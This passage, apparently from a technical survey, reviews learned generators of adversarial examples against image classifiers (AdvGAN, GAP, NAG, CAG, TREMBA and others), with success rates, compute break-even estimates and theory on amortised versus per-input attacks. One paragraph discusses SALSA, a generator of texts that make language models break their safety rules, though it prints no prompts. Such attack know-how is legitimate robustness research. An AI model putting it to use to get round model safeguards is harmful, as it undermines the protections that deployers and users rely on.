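When AdvGAN had full access during training to a public network produced by the same method, it reduced that network's accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% for PGD in the same test. However, PGD is weaker when run only once. After Mądry and colleagues released the secret network, 100 steps of PGD left it with 92.52% accuracy, but 50 random restarts lowered that to 89.62%, and by 2021 other searches had lowered it to 88.00%. The two networks have different weights, so a difference of half a point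 means little, but one pass through a trained generator roughly matched 5,000 gradient steps per digit. Amos describes such cases, where a learned model does well because a gradient-based search often gets stuck.

### Enforcing the budget: GAP

*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2018) used similar generators for both universal and image-dependent attacks. Its method, GAP, multiplies the generator's output by min(1, ε/‖G(x)‖), which shrinks any perturbation that exceeds the budget and leaves the others unchanged. GAP then adds the result to the picture, clips the pixels to the valid range, and passes the picture to the classifier. Every perturbation therefore stays within the budget, in training and in use, which ATN's penalty could not guarantee.

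GAP trains the generator without a discriminator. For a targeted attack, it minimises the logarithm of the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the target class. For a universal perturbation, the generator receives one fixed pattern of random noise instead of an image, and the same output is used to perturb every image. Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding a discriminator to this version and got worse results, so the improvement AdvGAN got from a discriminator on digits does not hold generally.

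Comparing the two versions of GAP shows how adapting the perturbation to each picture affects the fooling rate. The table gives fooling rates for untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation budget of 10 out of 255.

| Classifier | Same perturbation for all pictures | Perturbation adapted to each picture |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| VGG-19 | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Inception v3 | 82.7% | 98.3% |

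Adapting the perturbation to each image made the attack on VGG-16 slightly weaker. An image-dependent map could always output the best universal perturbation, so the best such map must be at least as strong. The drop must therefore come from the limits of this generator or its training. Adapting helped much more in targeted attacks on Inception v3, where it raised the average success rate over ten randomly chosen target classes from 52.0% to 89.1%.

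GAP also attacked a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. With the same budget, image-dependent perturbations made 96.3% of the pixels take the labels of a picture chosen in advance, compared with 92.1% for a universal perturbation.

In *Once a MAN*, Han, Dong and colleagues (2019) compared ATN and GAP with every perturbation scaled to the same ℓ2 size. In targeted attacks on VGG-16, ATN succeeded on 88.2% of ImageNet pictures and GAP on 99.9%. When pictures made for VGG-16 were shown to VGG-19, the rates fell to 55.7% and 70.8%. Neither method reached 1% against two ResNets, which have a different design. For a carefully trained generator, then, fooling the model it trained on is easier than fooling other models.

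### A distribution of universal perturbations: NAG

Each method described so far returns one perturbation for a given input. In *NAG* (also 2018), Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues trained a generator to produce many different universal perturbations. The generator turns ten random numbers z into a pattern δ, with each pixel value between −10 and 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. Each new draw of z gives another perturbation, which the attacker can add to any picture.

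NAG resembles a GAN in which the frozen target classifier replaces the discriminator. There is no dataset of good universal perturbations for the generator to imitate, so Mopuri and colleagues train it on two objectives instead. The fooling loss is −log(1 − q′), where q′ is the probability that the classifier still gives its original answer after the perturbation is added. On its own, this loss would allow the generator to return the same effective pattern for every z. The diversity loss prevents this by rewarding the generator when adding two different perturbations to the same picture produces classifier outputs that are far apart.

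The generated perturbations fooled GoogLeNet on 90.4% of pictures on average, compared with 78.9% for the original universal perturbation. On VGG-16 they did slightly worse, with 77.6% against 78.3%. They also led to more varied mistakes. For VGG-F, 257 classes made up 95% of all predictions, right or wrong, compared with 173 for the original method. When Mopuri and colleagues moved in small steps from one z to another, the patterns changed gradually and the fooling rate against ResNet-152 stayed between 87.3% and 88.2%, so the generator had learned more than a handful of isolated patterns.

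Mopuri and colleagues justify NAG by saying that repeated runs of the original algorithm produce very similar perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had called the perturbations from their own repeated runs diverse, because the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, where identical patterns would score 1. Both descriptions can be right, since two textures can look alike without matching pixel by pixel. In practice, NAG's advantage is that it produces a new perturbation with one forward pass instead of another run of the algorithm.

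NAG was an early method that learned a distribution of perturbations, but it covers only perturbations that work regardless of the picture. It also cannot give the probability of a particular perturbation. Mopuri and colleagues report averages over many draws, so their results don't show how much an attacker would gain by trying several perturbations on the same picture.

### One network for all target classes

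ATN, AdvGAN and GAP need a separate generator for each target class, which means 1,000 generators for ImageNet. Han and colleagues calculate that training all 1,000 would take 120 million iterations for ATN or GAP. Their own method, MAN, needs 280,000 because a single generator receives the target class as a second input. During training, each picture gets a randomly chosen target. MAN encodes the class as numbers and combines them with the features the generator has extracted from the picture, either by appending them as extra channels or by using them to strengthen some channels and weaken others.

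MAN, which uses one network for 1,000 targets, was almost as effective as versions trained for a single target. It succeeded against VGG-16 in 99.2% of cases on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with ten random targets each, while the single-target versions reached 99.9% in a slightly different test. *GAP++* (2020) applies the same idea to GAP's generator. It supplies the target label as a conditional vector alongside the picture, according to *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023).

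*CAG* (Phan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) stores a trainable image-sized grid of numbers for each class. The generator receives the clean photograph, the grids for the true and target classes, and a class activation map, which marks the regions that most influenced a classifier's answer. CAG therefore still needs a classifier at the time of attack to compute the map. A second term in the loss encourages the altered photograph's map for the target class to resemble the clean photograph's map for the true class. This concentrates the changes on the object, where defences that smooth the background cannot easily remove them.

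CAG takes up 222 megabytes for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while a separate GAP generator for each class would need about 30 gigabytes. CAG's average success rate against the three classifiers used in its training was 97.1%. Phan and colleagues did not have the resources to train 1,000 GAP generators for comparison, so they trained five. On those five targets, the better GAP version averaged 98.1% and CAG averaged 97.7%.

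*AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) extended AdvGAN by giving the discriminator a second task. Besides detecting altered images, the discriminator must classify them correctly, and it trains throughout on adversarial examples from a conventional attack to get better at this. The generator must fool both this discriminator and the target model. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, AI-GAN made the target model output the attacker's chosen wrong class in 87.8% of cases.

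On CIFAR-10, AI-GAN reached attack success rates of 95.4% against a ResNet and 95.8% against a wider one. Bai and colleagues list 99.3% and 94.7% for AdvGAN, but Xiao and colleagues report 99.3% for the wider network, so the two figures seem to be swapped. If so, AI-GAN was slightly stronger than AdvGAN against the first network and weaker against the wider one. Its main advantage over AdvGAN is that it needs only one generator.

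Bai and colleagues also tested examples made for ordinary networks on hardened versions of the same networks. PGD did better than AdvGAN in 7 of 12 such comparisons, and AI-GAN did better than PGD in 10, mostly by less than four percentage points. No method had a success rate above 24%. In similar tests, Xiao and colleagues had compared AdvGAN only with FGSM and an optimisation attack like Carlini and Wagner's, so its advantage looked more general than it was.

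### When training pays for itself

All of these generators are fast once trained. In the most striking measurement, CAG altered 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in 1.44 seconds, while PGD with up to 50 steps took 12 minutes and 56 seconds, or 539 times as long. The claim that CAG is at least 500 times faster is based on this comparison.

CAG was slightly weaker than PGD, succeeding on 97.3% of the pictures compared with 99.6% at nearly equal perturbation sizes. Carlini and Wagner's attack took more than ten hours for 1,000 pictures, but it succeeded on 99.9% of them with perturbations less than a tenth as large.

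The timings for CAG, AdvGAN, GAP and AI-GAN all exclude training, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge for AdvGAN. CAG's time of 1.44 seconds, for example, leaves out the 500 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set used to train it. Baluja and Fischer say only that their ImageNet networks trained in hours, while Han and colleagues report the number of training iterations but not how long they took.

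A rough calculation shows how many pictures an attacker must process before training pays off. Suppose the generator and the classifier are equally large. Count a forward pass through either as 1 unit of computation and a backward pass as 2. Each training picture then costs 6 units: 1 for the generator, 1 for the classifier, and 4 for the backward passes through both. Training on 50,000 pictures for 10 epochs, or complete passes through the set, costs

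50,000 × 10 × 6 = 3 million units.

After training, the generator takes 1 unit of computation per picture. An iterative attack takes 3 units per step, so with ten steps it takes 30, and the generator saves 29. At that rate, the generator makes up for the 3,000,000 units used in training after 3,000,000 / 29, or about 103,000 pictures. Against a 100-step attack it saves 299 units per picture and breaks even after about 10,000 pictures. Against FGSM it saves only 2 and breaks even after 1.5 million.

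Assuming that a backward pass takes 2 units somewhat favours the generator. An attack needs gradients only for the pixels, which take closer to 1 unit, while 2 is reasonable when the pass also computes gradients for the weights. If each backward pass through the frozen classifier takes 1 unit, the break-even points rise to about 132,000 and 12,600 pictures.

The next table applies the original count to published training runs. It still assumes a generator as large as the classifier and leaves out extras such as CAG's activation maps.

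| Training run | Pictures processed in training | Break-even against 10 steps | Break-even against 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 500,000 | 103,000 | 10,000 |
| Baluja and Fischer, one ImageNet target | 128,000 | 26,000 | 2,600 |
| Han and colleagues, all ImageNet targets | 9 million | 1.9 million | 180,000 |
| Phan and colleagues, all CIFAR-10 targets | 25 million | 5.2 million | 500,000 |

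Including training, CAG would use more computation than the 50-step PGD attack in its own speed test until it had attacked about a million pictures, a hundred times as many as the test used. By the same count, part of the 539-fold speedup probably has nothing to do with learning. Fifty PGD steps take 150 units of computation, so a generator as large as the classifier would be 150 times faster. The rest of the speedup must come from a smaller generator or from slower software for PGD.

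Other published times vary just as much with the implementation. Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN took under 0.01 seconds for 1,000 pictures, while an optimisation attack took more than three hours. Bai and colleagues repeat those figures and add a time of 0.7 seconds for PGD. At that speed, PGD could produce about five million adversarial examples for every hour spent training a generator. Poursaeed and colleagues report 0.28 milliseconds per picture for attacks on Inception v3, but 336 milliseconds for street scenes with the same type of generator. The street scenes have about six times as many pixels, which cannot explain a 1,200-fold difference in time.

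A trained generator saves computation when an attacker needs a very large number of adversarial examples for a model that stays the same. If the owner retrains the model, the attacker may have to train the generator again. The generator can still be worthwhile for fewer images if the attacker has plenty of time beforehand but must respond instantly, as with live video.

Training a generator can save queries after far fewer pictures than it takes to save computation. If an attacker uses AdvGAN's dynamic distillation with 50,000 pictures and sends the generator's outputs to the target in ten rounds, training takes 550,000 queries, including one for each clean picture. The targeted NES attack, with a median of 11,550 queries per picture, would use that many on about 48 pictures. This comparison favours AdvGAN, which attacked smaller classifiers and succeeded 78.5% to 94.0% of the time, while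 NES attacked a large ImageNet classifier and succeeded 99.2% of the time. But after training, AdvGAN needs no further queries to produce adversarial examples.

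## What theory says a learned map can lose

In principle, an attacker loses nothing by replacing separate searches with a learned map, because the best possible map within the perturbation budget does as much damage on average as a perfect search on every input. A shortfall such as CAG's relative to PGD must therefore come from the network, its training data or its training objective.

### The best map and the best search

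Write ℓ(x, y) for the loss L(f(x), y) of a fixed classifier f, and B(x) for the set of pictures within ε of x. The claim is that

sup over g of E[ℓ(g(x, y), y)] = E[max over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(x′, y)].

E is the average over clean inputs and their labels. The left side is the highest average loss that maps can reach or approach when every output g(x, y) lies in B(x). The right side is the average of the highest loss found for each input separately.

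The left side cannot be larger, because g(x, y) is always one of the candidates in B(x). Showing that it is not smaller requires combining the separate solutions into one map. A lookup table is enough if there are finitely many clean inputs, but if there are infinitely many, choosing each solution separately could give a map so irregular that its average loss is undefined. The map therefore has to be measurable, which means that the set of inputs it sends to any ordinary region of outputs has a well-defined probability.

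If the loss is continuous, as it is for ordinary neural networks, the attacker can construct such a map in three steps:

1. List all perturbations within the budget whose entries are rational numbers, as δ₁, δ₂ and so on. The list is infinite, but it contains perturbations arbitrarily close to every allowed one.
2. Choose a small tolerance η.
3. Send each x to x + δₖ, where δₖ is the first perturbation on the list that brings the loss within η of its maximum for that x.

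Comparing losses along the list determines which inputs receive δₖ, and the set of these inputs is measurable because the comparisons are countable. The map's average loss is within η of the right-hand side, and the attacker can make η as small as they like.

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove the equality under a weaker condition. The loss may jump, as long as it takes the higher value at the jump, and some map then reaches the maximum exactly. They also prove the equality for the error rate of a two-class classifier. In that setting, they show that the set of points within ε of an ordinary decision region can be so irregular that the share of inputs an attacker can fool has no value under the usual definition of probability. They fix this by enlarging the family of sets that count as measurable. The problem is unlikely to arise with a real network.

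Pydi and Jog's maps can use the true label as well as the image. In principle, the attacker can always get this label from f(x), because the classifier is right about every clean input. But a generator that receives only the image has to infer the class, which uses some of its capacity.

Their result also covers maps with added randomness. Against one known classifier, randomness cannot raise the average loss, because the average loss over several outputs is never higher than the highest loss among them.

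### Moving a distribution

An attacker can also choose a distribution of adversarial inputs instead of a map. The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest δ for which you can turn the first into the second without moving any probability further than δ. Pydi and Jog prove that searching each input separately gives the same average loss as choosing the worst distribution within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the clean one. This is the optimal transport view of adversarial examples, named after the branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to rearrange one distribution into another. The result means that an attack like DTA, which translates the clean distribution into an adversarial one, doesn't lose strength merely by working with distributions.

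Researchers on defences came to the same view from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst distribution in a neighbourhood of the training data. Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, present it as an extension of training on adversarial examples. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, limit the average cost of the changes instead of the largest change. The attacker can then spend more on some pictures and nothing on hopeless ones. If c(x′, x) is the cost of changing x to x′ and ρ is the average budget, the highest average loss equals

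the minimum over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E[sup over x′ of (ℓ(x′, y) − γ·c(x′, x))] }.

γ is a penalty per unit of change. Once it is fixed, the attacker can again solve each picture's problem separately, so even a shared budget links the searches only through γ. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) proves a related result for squared distances, where a measurable map transforms the original distribution into the worst-case distribution.

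A high price also makes the best map easier to learn. Let the cost be half the squared Euclidean distance, and let L be the fastest rate at which the gradient of the loss can change. If γ is greater than L, each picture's problem has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. At that peak x*, the pull of the loss balances the price:

x* = x + ∇ℓ(x*)/γ

So if two clean pictures are a distance d apart, their best altered versions are at most d·γ/(γ − L) apart. When γ = 2L, this bound is 2d. The solutions are unique and change gradually as the clean picture changes. Amos lists unique solutions and a smooth, predictable solution map among the conditions under which learned maps work well.

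A high penalty on perturbation size allows only small perturbations, however. When Sinha and colleagues lowered the penalty in an experiment on handwritten digits, the search for the worst perturbation was no longer guaranteed to have a single peak for more than 10% of the images. They also prove that this search is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, the most common type of unit. No known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time, so PGD and AutoAttack only approximate the "perfect search" on the right side of the equality. AdvGAN could therefore beat a single run of PGD without contradicting the theory.

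### One generator against a family of classifiers

The equality concerns one known classifier. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, consider an attacker who cannot query the target and knows only a family F that it belongs to, such as all networks with a certain architecture. They train a generator g against an opponent from that family:

max over g, min over f in F, of E[ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y)]

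Here z is random noise. The opponent f keeps learning to classify the generator's outputs correctly, while the generator keeps learning changes that still fool f. The method isn't a GAN because it has no discriminator to tell real pictures from altered ones.

When an attack must fool a whole family of classifiers, the best perturbation for one input can depend on those chosen for the others. Suppose every picture has two possible perturbations, one that fools only classifier A and one that fools only classifier B. Searching each picture for a perturbation that fools both will find nothing, but a map that uses the first perturbation on half of the pictures and the second on the rest makes each classifier wrong on half of them. Choosing at random for each picture has the same effect. With two classifiers, an attacker could build this mixture by hand using per-example optimisation, but with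 a large family it makes sense to learn the right mixture.

Bose and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the game between generator and classifier has the same optimal loss whichever player moves first. The game then has an equilibrium, and its generator achieves at least that average loss against every classifier in the family. The proof requires a generator that can represent any measurable map and a family that contains every average of two of its members. Linear classifiers on fixed features meet the second condition, but neural networks with a fixed architecture don't. Bose and colleagues argue that such networks come close to meeting it, so the theorem motivates their method but doesn't guarantee its performance.

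Linear classifiers also show how simple an optimal map can be. Suppose the classes are y = +1 and y = −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x. As in the four-pixel example of FGSM, the best perturbation follows the signs of the weights and is −y·ε·sign(w). It depends only on the label, not on the picture, so a generator has just two patterns to learn, one for each class. In the full game, the classifier's best response is logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of its absolute weights. If none of the resulting weights is zero, this classifier and the shifts computed from its weights form the equilibrium.

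For richer families of classifiers, the best attack depends more on the input. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, Bose and colleagues found that the best attack on linear classifiers moves each crescent as a block, while the best attack on polynomial classifiers pushes the tips of the crescents towards each other.

In experiments with neural networks, Bose and colleagues added a term that rewards the opponent for classifying clean pictures correctly. Without it, the generator would train against classifiers that nobody would deploy. They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8 out of 255. A generator trained on VGG-16 caused error rates of 85.2% to 97.5% in networks of five architectures, while the best of three per-example transfer attacks caused 58.8% to 65.1%. These rates include mistakes on unaltered pictures, which ranged from 6.8% to 13.1%. The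 generator's advantage was much smaller against a network hardened with PGD examples, where the error rate was 12.9% without an attack, 17.2% under the best competing attack and 21.6% under the generator. They had not yet scaled the method to ImageNet.

### Where real maps lose

A small example shows what an attack can lose when its learned map is simpler than the problem. Points are spread uniformly over the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates, and a point's class is the sign of x₁·x₂, so adjacent quadrants have opposite classes. The classifier applies this rule and classifies every clean point correctly. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.1.

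| Attack | Points fooled |
|---|---|
| Separate search for each point | 19% |
| Both coordinates 0.1 towards zero | 18% |
| Best shift for each class | 10% |
| Best single shift for all points | 9.5% |

To fool the classifier, the attacker must change the sign of exactly one coordinate. This is possible whenever at least one of the two is within 0.1 of zero, which has probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A simple rule that moves both coordinates towards zero changes each sign with probability 0.1. It succeeds on 2 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 18% of points, and misses the 1% where both signs change because the product then keeps its sign.

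A single shift of 0.1 along both coordinates changes a coordinate's sign only if the point lies on the correct side of zero, which halves the probability to 0.05. Exactly one sign changes in 2 · 0.05 · 0.95 = 9.5% of cases. Using a different shift for each class, which is optimal against a linear classifier, raises this only to 10%, because each class occupies two opposite quadrants that need opposite shifts. A map that ignores most of the differences between inputs thus loses about half of the possible successes.

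Even if a map's perturbation depends on the input, a map with limited capacity may not change it quickly enough as the input changes. On the line x₂ = 0.5, for example, only a change in the sign of x₁ can fool the classifier. The map must subtract more than 0.03 from x₁ at x₁ = 0.03 and add more than 0.03 at x₁ = −0.03, so the perturbation must change by more than 0.06 over a distance of 0.06. If a network's perturbation never changes faster than its input, the network can fool points on only one side of zero, and a constant shift does just as well on this line. Baluja and Fischer's perturbation networks, which added nearly the same pattern to every photograph, may have had a similar limitation.

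The most careful measurements of this kind of loss come from the encoders of variational autoencoders. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, divide the encoder's total shortfall into two parts:

- The approximation gap remains even after a separate search for each picture, because the chosen family of distributions, usually simple bell-shaped ones, doesn't contain the correct answer.
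- The amortisation gap is the further loss from using the encoder's output in place of the result of that search.

Both gaps are measured in nats, units of natural logarithm. On handwritten digits they were about equal, at 1.43 for approximation and 1.34 for amortisation. On pictures of clothing they were 3.06 and 4.22, and on a simplified version of CIFAR-10 they were 14.75 and 37.47. The amortisation gap, which is the part due to the map, became the larger one as the pictures became harder. These gaps are losses of likelihood, not of attack success, so only the pattern applies to attacks, not the sizes.

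A larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap from 1.34 to 1.11 on digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 on clothing. When Cremer and colleagues replaced the encoder for digits with a single linear layer, the gap rose to 43.22. They then made this weak encoder output a normalizing flow instead of a bell-shaped distribution, and the gap fell to 12.86. The approximation gap, which a flow is meant to reduce, fell only from 1.91 to 0.43. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the flow's extra parameters, which made the map more capable. The same could be true of an attack that uses a flow, so a higher success rate wouldn't by itself show that learning a distribution helps.

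**Finite training data.** More capacity also makes it easier for an encoder to memorise its training examples. Cremer and colleagues trained several models on 50,000 pictures of clothing. A model with a larger encoder and one with a flow described new pictures about equally well when each picture got its own careful estimate. The larger encoder's direct outputs were clearly worse, however, because it had overfitted to the training pictures. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends restricting the encoder's capacity.

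If an attacker trains on 100 points in the chessboard example, about 19 of them will be within reach of a boundary. The perfect map and the rule that moves both coordinates towards zero differ only at points where both coordinates are within 0.1 of zero. There is a 37% chance that the training set contains no such points, in which case the two maps get identical training scores. A learned map can easily fail on rare kinds of input, while a separate search for each input doesn't depend on training examples.

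The equality between maps and searches also holds only for the average over the clean distribution. A map that is optimal for holiday photographs may do anything to an X-ray, because X-rays have almost no weight in that average.

**A mismatched objective.** An attacker wants to cause errors but trains the map on a loss, which may not track the number of errors. Suppose the attacker of the chessboard classifier minimises the average margin y·x₁·x₂, which is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. This works for a perfect search, which can push the margin below zero at exactly the points that the attacker can fool. It fails for a map limited to a single shift, because the effects on the four quadrants cancel out and every constant shift gives an average margin of exactly 0.25. The best shift, which fools 9.5% of points, therefore has the same loss as no shift at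 all, and training has no basis for choosing it.

Training a map to imitate the results of a search creates a different mismatch. The point (0.02, 0.02) has two good adversarial versions, (−0.08, 0.02) and (0.02, −0.08). If the search returns each half the time, a map trained to minimise squared error learns to output their average, (−0.03, −0.03). Both coordinates have then changed sign, so the classifier labels the point correctly again.

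Squared error can mislead even when the search gives a single answer. Amos points out that it ignores how the objective varies around the solution. Suppose the search has moved (0.05, 0.5) to (−0.01, 0.5). An output of (0.01, 0.5) fails and an output of (−0.01, 0.6) succeeds, but the first has the lower squared error because it is only 0.02 away from the search's answer, while the second is 0.1 away.

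Amos concludes that amortised methods usually can't match the accuracy of standard algorithms, but notes that a poor solution matters less when it is easy to detect. An attacker who can see the target's answer can check the map's output and run a slower search only where the map has failed.

### How closely a generator must imitate

A generator that learns a whole distribution avoids the problem of averaging, but its performance depends on how closely its distribution matches the one it imitates. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) gives a bound for its generator, which samples short texts that make language models break their safety rules.

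Let q be the distribution to imitate, p the generator's distribution, and J(s) the probability, between 0 and 1, that a sample s succeeds. The total variation distance is

TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ |p(s) − q(s)|,

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous samples. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same sample. The bound states that the expected success rates under p and q differ by at most TV(p, q).

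The proof starts from the difference between the success rates, which is Σ (p(s) − q(s))·J(s). This sum is largest when J is 1 wherever p is greater than q and 0 everywhere else, and it then equals the total excess of p over q. Both distributions add up to 1, so the total excess of q over p is the same size. Each excess is therefore ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|, which is the total variation distance. Swapping p and q gives the same limit in the other direction.

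If the original attack succeeds 85% of the time and the total variation distance is 0.1, the generator succeeds between 75% and 95% of the time. This bound applies to single attempts. With N independent attempts, the limit on the difference in success rates rises to 1 − (1 − TV(p, q))^N. At a distance of 0.1, the limit for best-of-ten success is 65 percentage points.

Generators such as DTA's learn by maximising likelihood, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality connects this to the bound:

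TV(p, q) ≤ √(½ · KL(q‖p)), where KL(q‖p) = Σ q(s) · log(q(s)/p(s)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much less probable samples from q are under p than under q. Maximising the average log-likelihood of those samples under p also minimises this divergence, because the divergence equals the negative of that average plus a constant that depends only on q. Likelihood training therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of success.

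The limit is seldom low enough to be useful. A divergence of 0.02 nats guarantees a distance of at most 0.1, but a divergence of 2 nats guarantees only that the distance is at most 1, which is always true. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, 2 nats is about 0.000013 nats per pixel value, and no generator of such pictures is likely to be that accurate.

Rajput and Subramanyam's choice of q causes a more basic difficulty. They define q as the empirical distribution of their training data, a list of 1,686 successful texts with equal weight. If a share m of the generator's output is on this list, the total variation distance between the output distribution and q is at least 1 − m. A generator that produces mostly new texts has a distance close to 1, and the bound then allows any success rate from 0% to 100%. To make the distance small, the generator would have to repeat the list almost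 word for word, and the attacker could use the list instead. For pictures from a normalizing flow, the distance is exactly 1 and the divergence is infinite, because the flow spreads its probability over a continuum and any finite list has probability zero.

If we instead take q to be the unknown distribution from which the search draws its results, the bound is meaningful again, because a generator can be close to that distribution and still produce new samples. Rajput and Subramanyam acknowledge that their list is only a finite sample from it, and they offer the bound as an intuition for why imitation can work. But nobody can reliably measure the total variation distance between two distributions of long texts or large pictures from a few thousand samples. Testing the generator directly is far easier, since 1,000 independent attempts determine its success rate to within about three percentage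 points.

Total variation is also a strict measure, because it treats a near copy as completely different. On the chessboard, a generator that moves x₁ to −0.02 where the search moves it to −0.01 is at the maximum total variation distance from the search, yet it fools the classifier just as often. A Wasserstein distance would count the two as close. The difference in average loss is at most the Wasserstein distance multiplied by the steepest slope of the loss. This slope is large for a network that tiny changes can fool, so this bound is often weak too.

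## 2019 to 2026: combining a learned distribution with search on each input

An attacker can use a learned map to decide where to start a search for an adversarial example, or which kinds of change to try, and then run the search on each picture with queries or gradient steps. This takes longer than using the map's output directly, but the search can correct the map's mistakes.

### Distributions for one input and for all inputs

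Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, fit a probability distribution around one clean picture so that a sample from it is likely to be adversarial. Their attack, NAttack, draws random numbers z from a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and spread σ. It converts them into valid pixel values and clips the result to the perturbation budget, which gives a picture x′(z). It then adjusts μ to minimise

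J(μ) = E[m(x′(z))], where z = μ + σu and u is standard random noise.

The margin m is the amount by which the log-probability of the true class exceeds that of the strongest other class, or zero if the classifier is already wrong. Each update uses b samples:

μ ← μ − (η / bσ) · Σᵢ m̂ᵢ · uᵢ

Here η sets the step size, and m̂ᵢ is the margin of sample i after subtracting the average margin and dividing by the standard deviation. Each update moves μ towards samples with below-average margins and away from the others. The attack needs the target's scores but no gradients. Its default settings allow 600 updates of 300 samples each, or 180,000 queries per picture.

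NAttack finds a new μ for each picture, so it still optimises each input separately. It fooled six of 13 defended classifiers on every picture tested and five more on over 90% of pictures. Its lowest success rate was 47.9%, against a network that Mądry's group had trained on PGD examples.

Li and colleagues also compared NAttack with the older NES attack. Against one defence, NES succeeded on 42.3% of pictures. Clipping each sample before scoring it raised this to 54.7%, changing how the random numbers become pixels raised it to 83.3%, and normalising the margins raised it to 90.9%. NAttack reached 91.2%, so most of its advantage came from details of the search unrelated to learning across pictures.

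NAttack has one optional part that learns across pictures. Li and colleagues ran the attack on many training pictures, then trained a network to predict the resulting perturbation from the clean picture. The attack uses this prediction as its initial μ. On ImageNet, with 40 samples per update, this raised the success rate from 82% to 91.9% and cut the average time per successful attack from 71 to 48 seconds. Training the network to minimise squared error causes averaging, but this does less harm when a search follows.

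Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton (2019), in *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modeling*, train one model that produces a distribution of perturbations for any input. The model is built like a variational autoencoder, except that its decoder turns a randomly drawn code z (a short list of numbers) into a perturbation instead of a picture. Training aims to make the classifier err, keep the perturbation small, and keep the distribution of codes close to a standard one so that it doesn't shrink to a single code. There is no hard limit on the perturbation's size.

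The same design works for different kinds of data:

- For images, the decoder's output is added to the pixels.
- For text, the decoder produces one vector per word. The attack adds it to the vector that represents the original word and picks the vocabulary word nearest to the sum. This choice has no useful gradient, so during training a weighted average over the vocabulary approximates it.
- For graphs, in which the classifier labels each node, the attack changes the features of the target nodes or only those of their neighbours.

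Training requires the classifier's gradients. After training, if an attempt fails, the attacker can draw another code and try again, which needs only a hard-label query. This is the simplest possible search, since each attempt ignores the results of earlier ones. Bose and colleagues report that resampling clearly improves success on new inputs, but they count an input as a success if any of its N attempts works.

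### TREMBA: searching a generator's codes

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, use the target's scores to improve the code after each attempt. Their method, TREMBA, trains an encoder and a decoder against surrogate models before the attack. The encoder E compresses a clean picture x into a code z, and the decoder D turns the code into the perturbation

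δ = ε · tanh(D(z)).

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no code can produce a perturbation that exceeds the budget. For ImageNet, Huang and Zhang trained on 49,000 images for 500 epochs against four surrogates at once. With their layer sizes, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has a code of 1,568 numbers, about one for every hundred pixel values.

The attack on a new picture then has three steps:

1. Compute z = E(x) and query the target with the decoded perturbation. If this succeeds, stop.
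2. Add 20 random noise patterns to z, decode each result, and query the target with it. Use the scores to estimate, as in NES, how z should change.
3. Update z and repeat.

The next table compares TREMBA with three other searches. "PGD start" means that NES begins from an adversarial example computed on the surrogates. AutoZOOM also searches a short code, but its decoder was trained only to reconstruct ordinary pictures. The perturbation budget was about 8 out of 255, and each attack could make up to 50,000 queries per picture. If an attack succeeded on fewer pictures than the most successful attack, its query average counts each picture in the shortfall as 50,000 queries.

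| Attack | Ordinary VGG-19, targeted | Hardened ResNeXt-101, untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| NES on pixels | 94.9%, 12,283 queries | 29.7%, 26,526 queries |
| NES with PGD start | 96.3%, 6,854 queries | 32.8%, 20,446 queries |
| AutoZOOM | 25.8%, 40,195 queries | 38.8%, 14,605 queries |
| TREMBA | 98.5%, 853 queries | 49.6%, 5,985 queries |

On VGG-19, a good starting point reduced the number of queries by 44%, while TREMBA reduced it by 93%. TREMBA needs fewer queries because its decoder has learned which changes fool the surrogates, not because its code is small. AutoZOOM has a small code too, and when Huang and Zhang shrank it further, to 512 numbers, AutoZOOM's success rate in untargeted attacks on VGG-19 fell from 94.2% to 64.4%. They did not run a pixel search from TREMBA's own starting perturbation, however, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the starting point and how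 much from searching codes.

In easier attacks, the generator's first output was usually enough without any search. With a budget of about 13 out of 255, untargeted attacks on VGG-19 always succeeded and took eight queries on average. Each search step takes 20 queries, so the first output must have been enough for at least 60% of the pictures. TREMBA also fooled Google's commercial image-recognition service on nine of ten pictures, with an average of eight queries. NES fooled it on seven, with an average of 245.

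Against hardened networks, Huang and Zhang tried to improve the starting code by gradient descent on the surrogate before sending any queries. This removes part of the amortisation gap on the surrogate, but the best code for the surrogate is not always a good one for the target. The average number of queries fell from 5,985 to 4,771 on ImageNet but rose from 2,528 to 4,994 on CIFAR-10.

TREMBA sends no queries to the target model during training, unlike AdvGAN's dynamic distillation. An attacker can reuse the same generator against several target models, but targeted attacks need a separate generator for each target class.

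### AdvFlow: searching the hidden space of a flow

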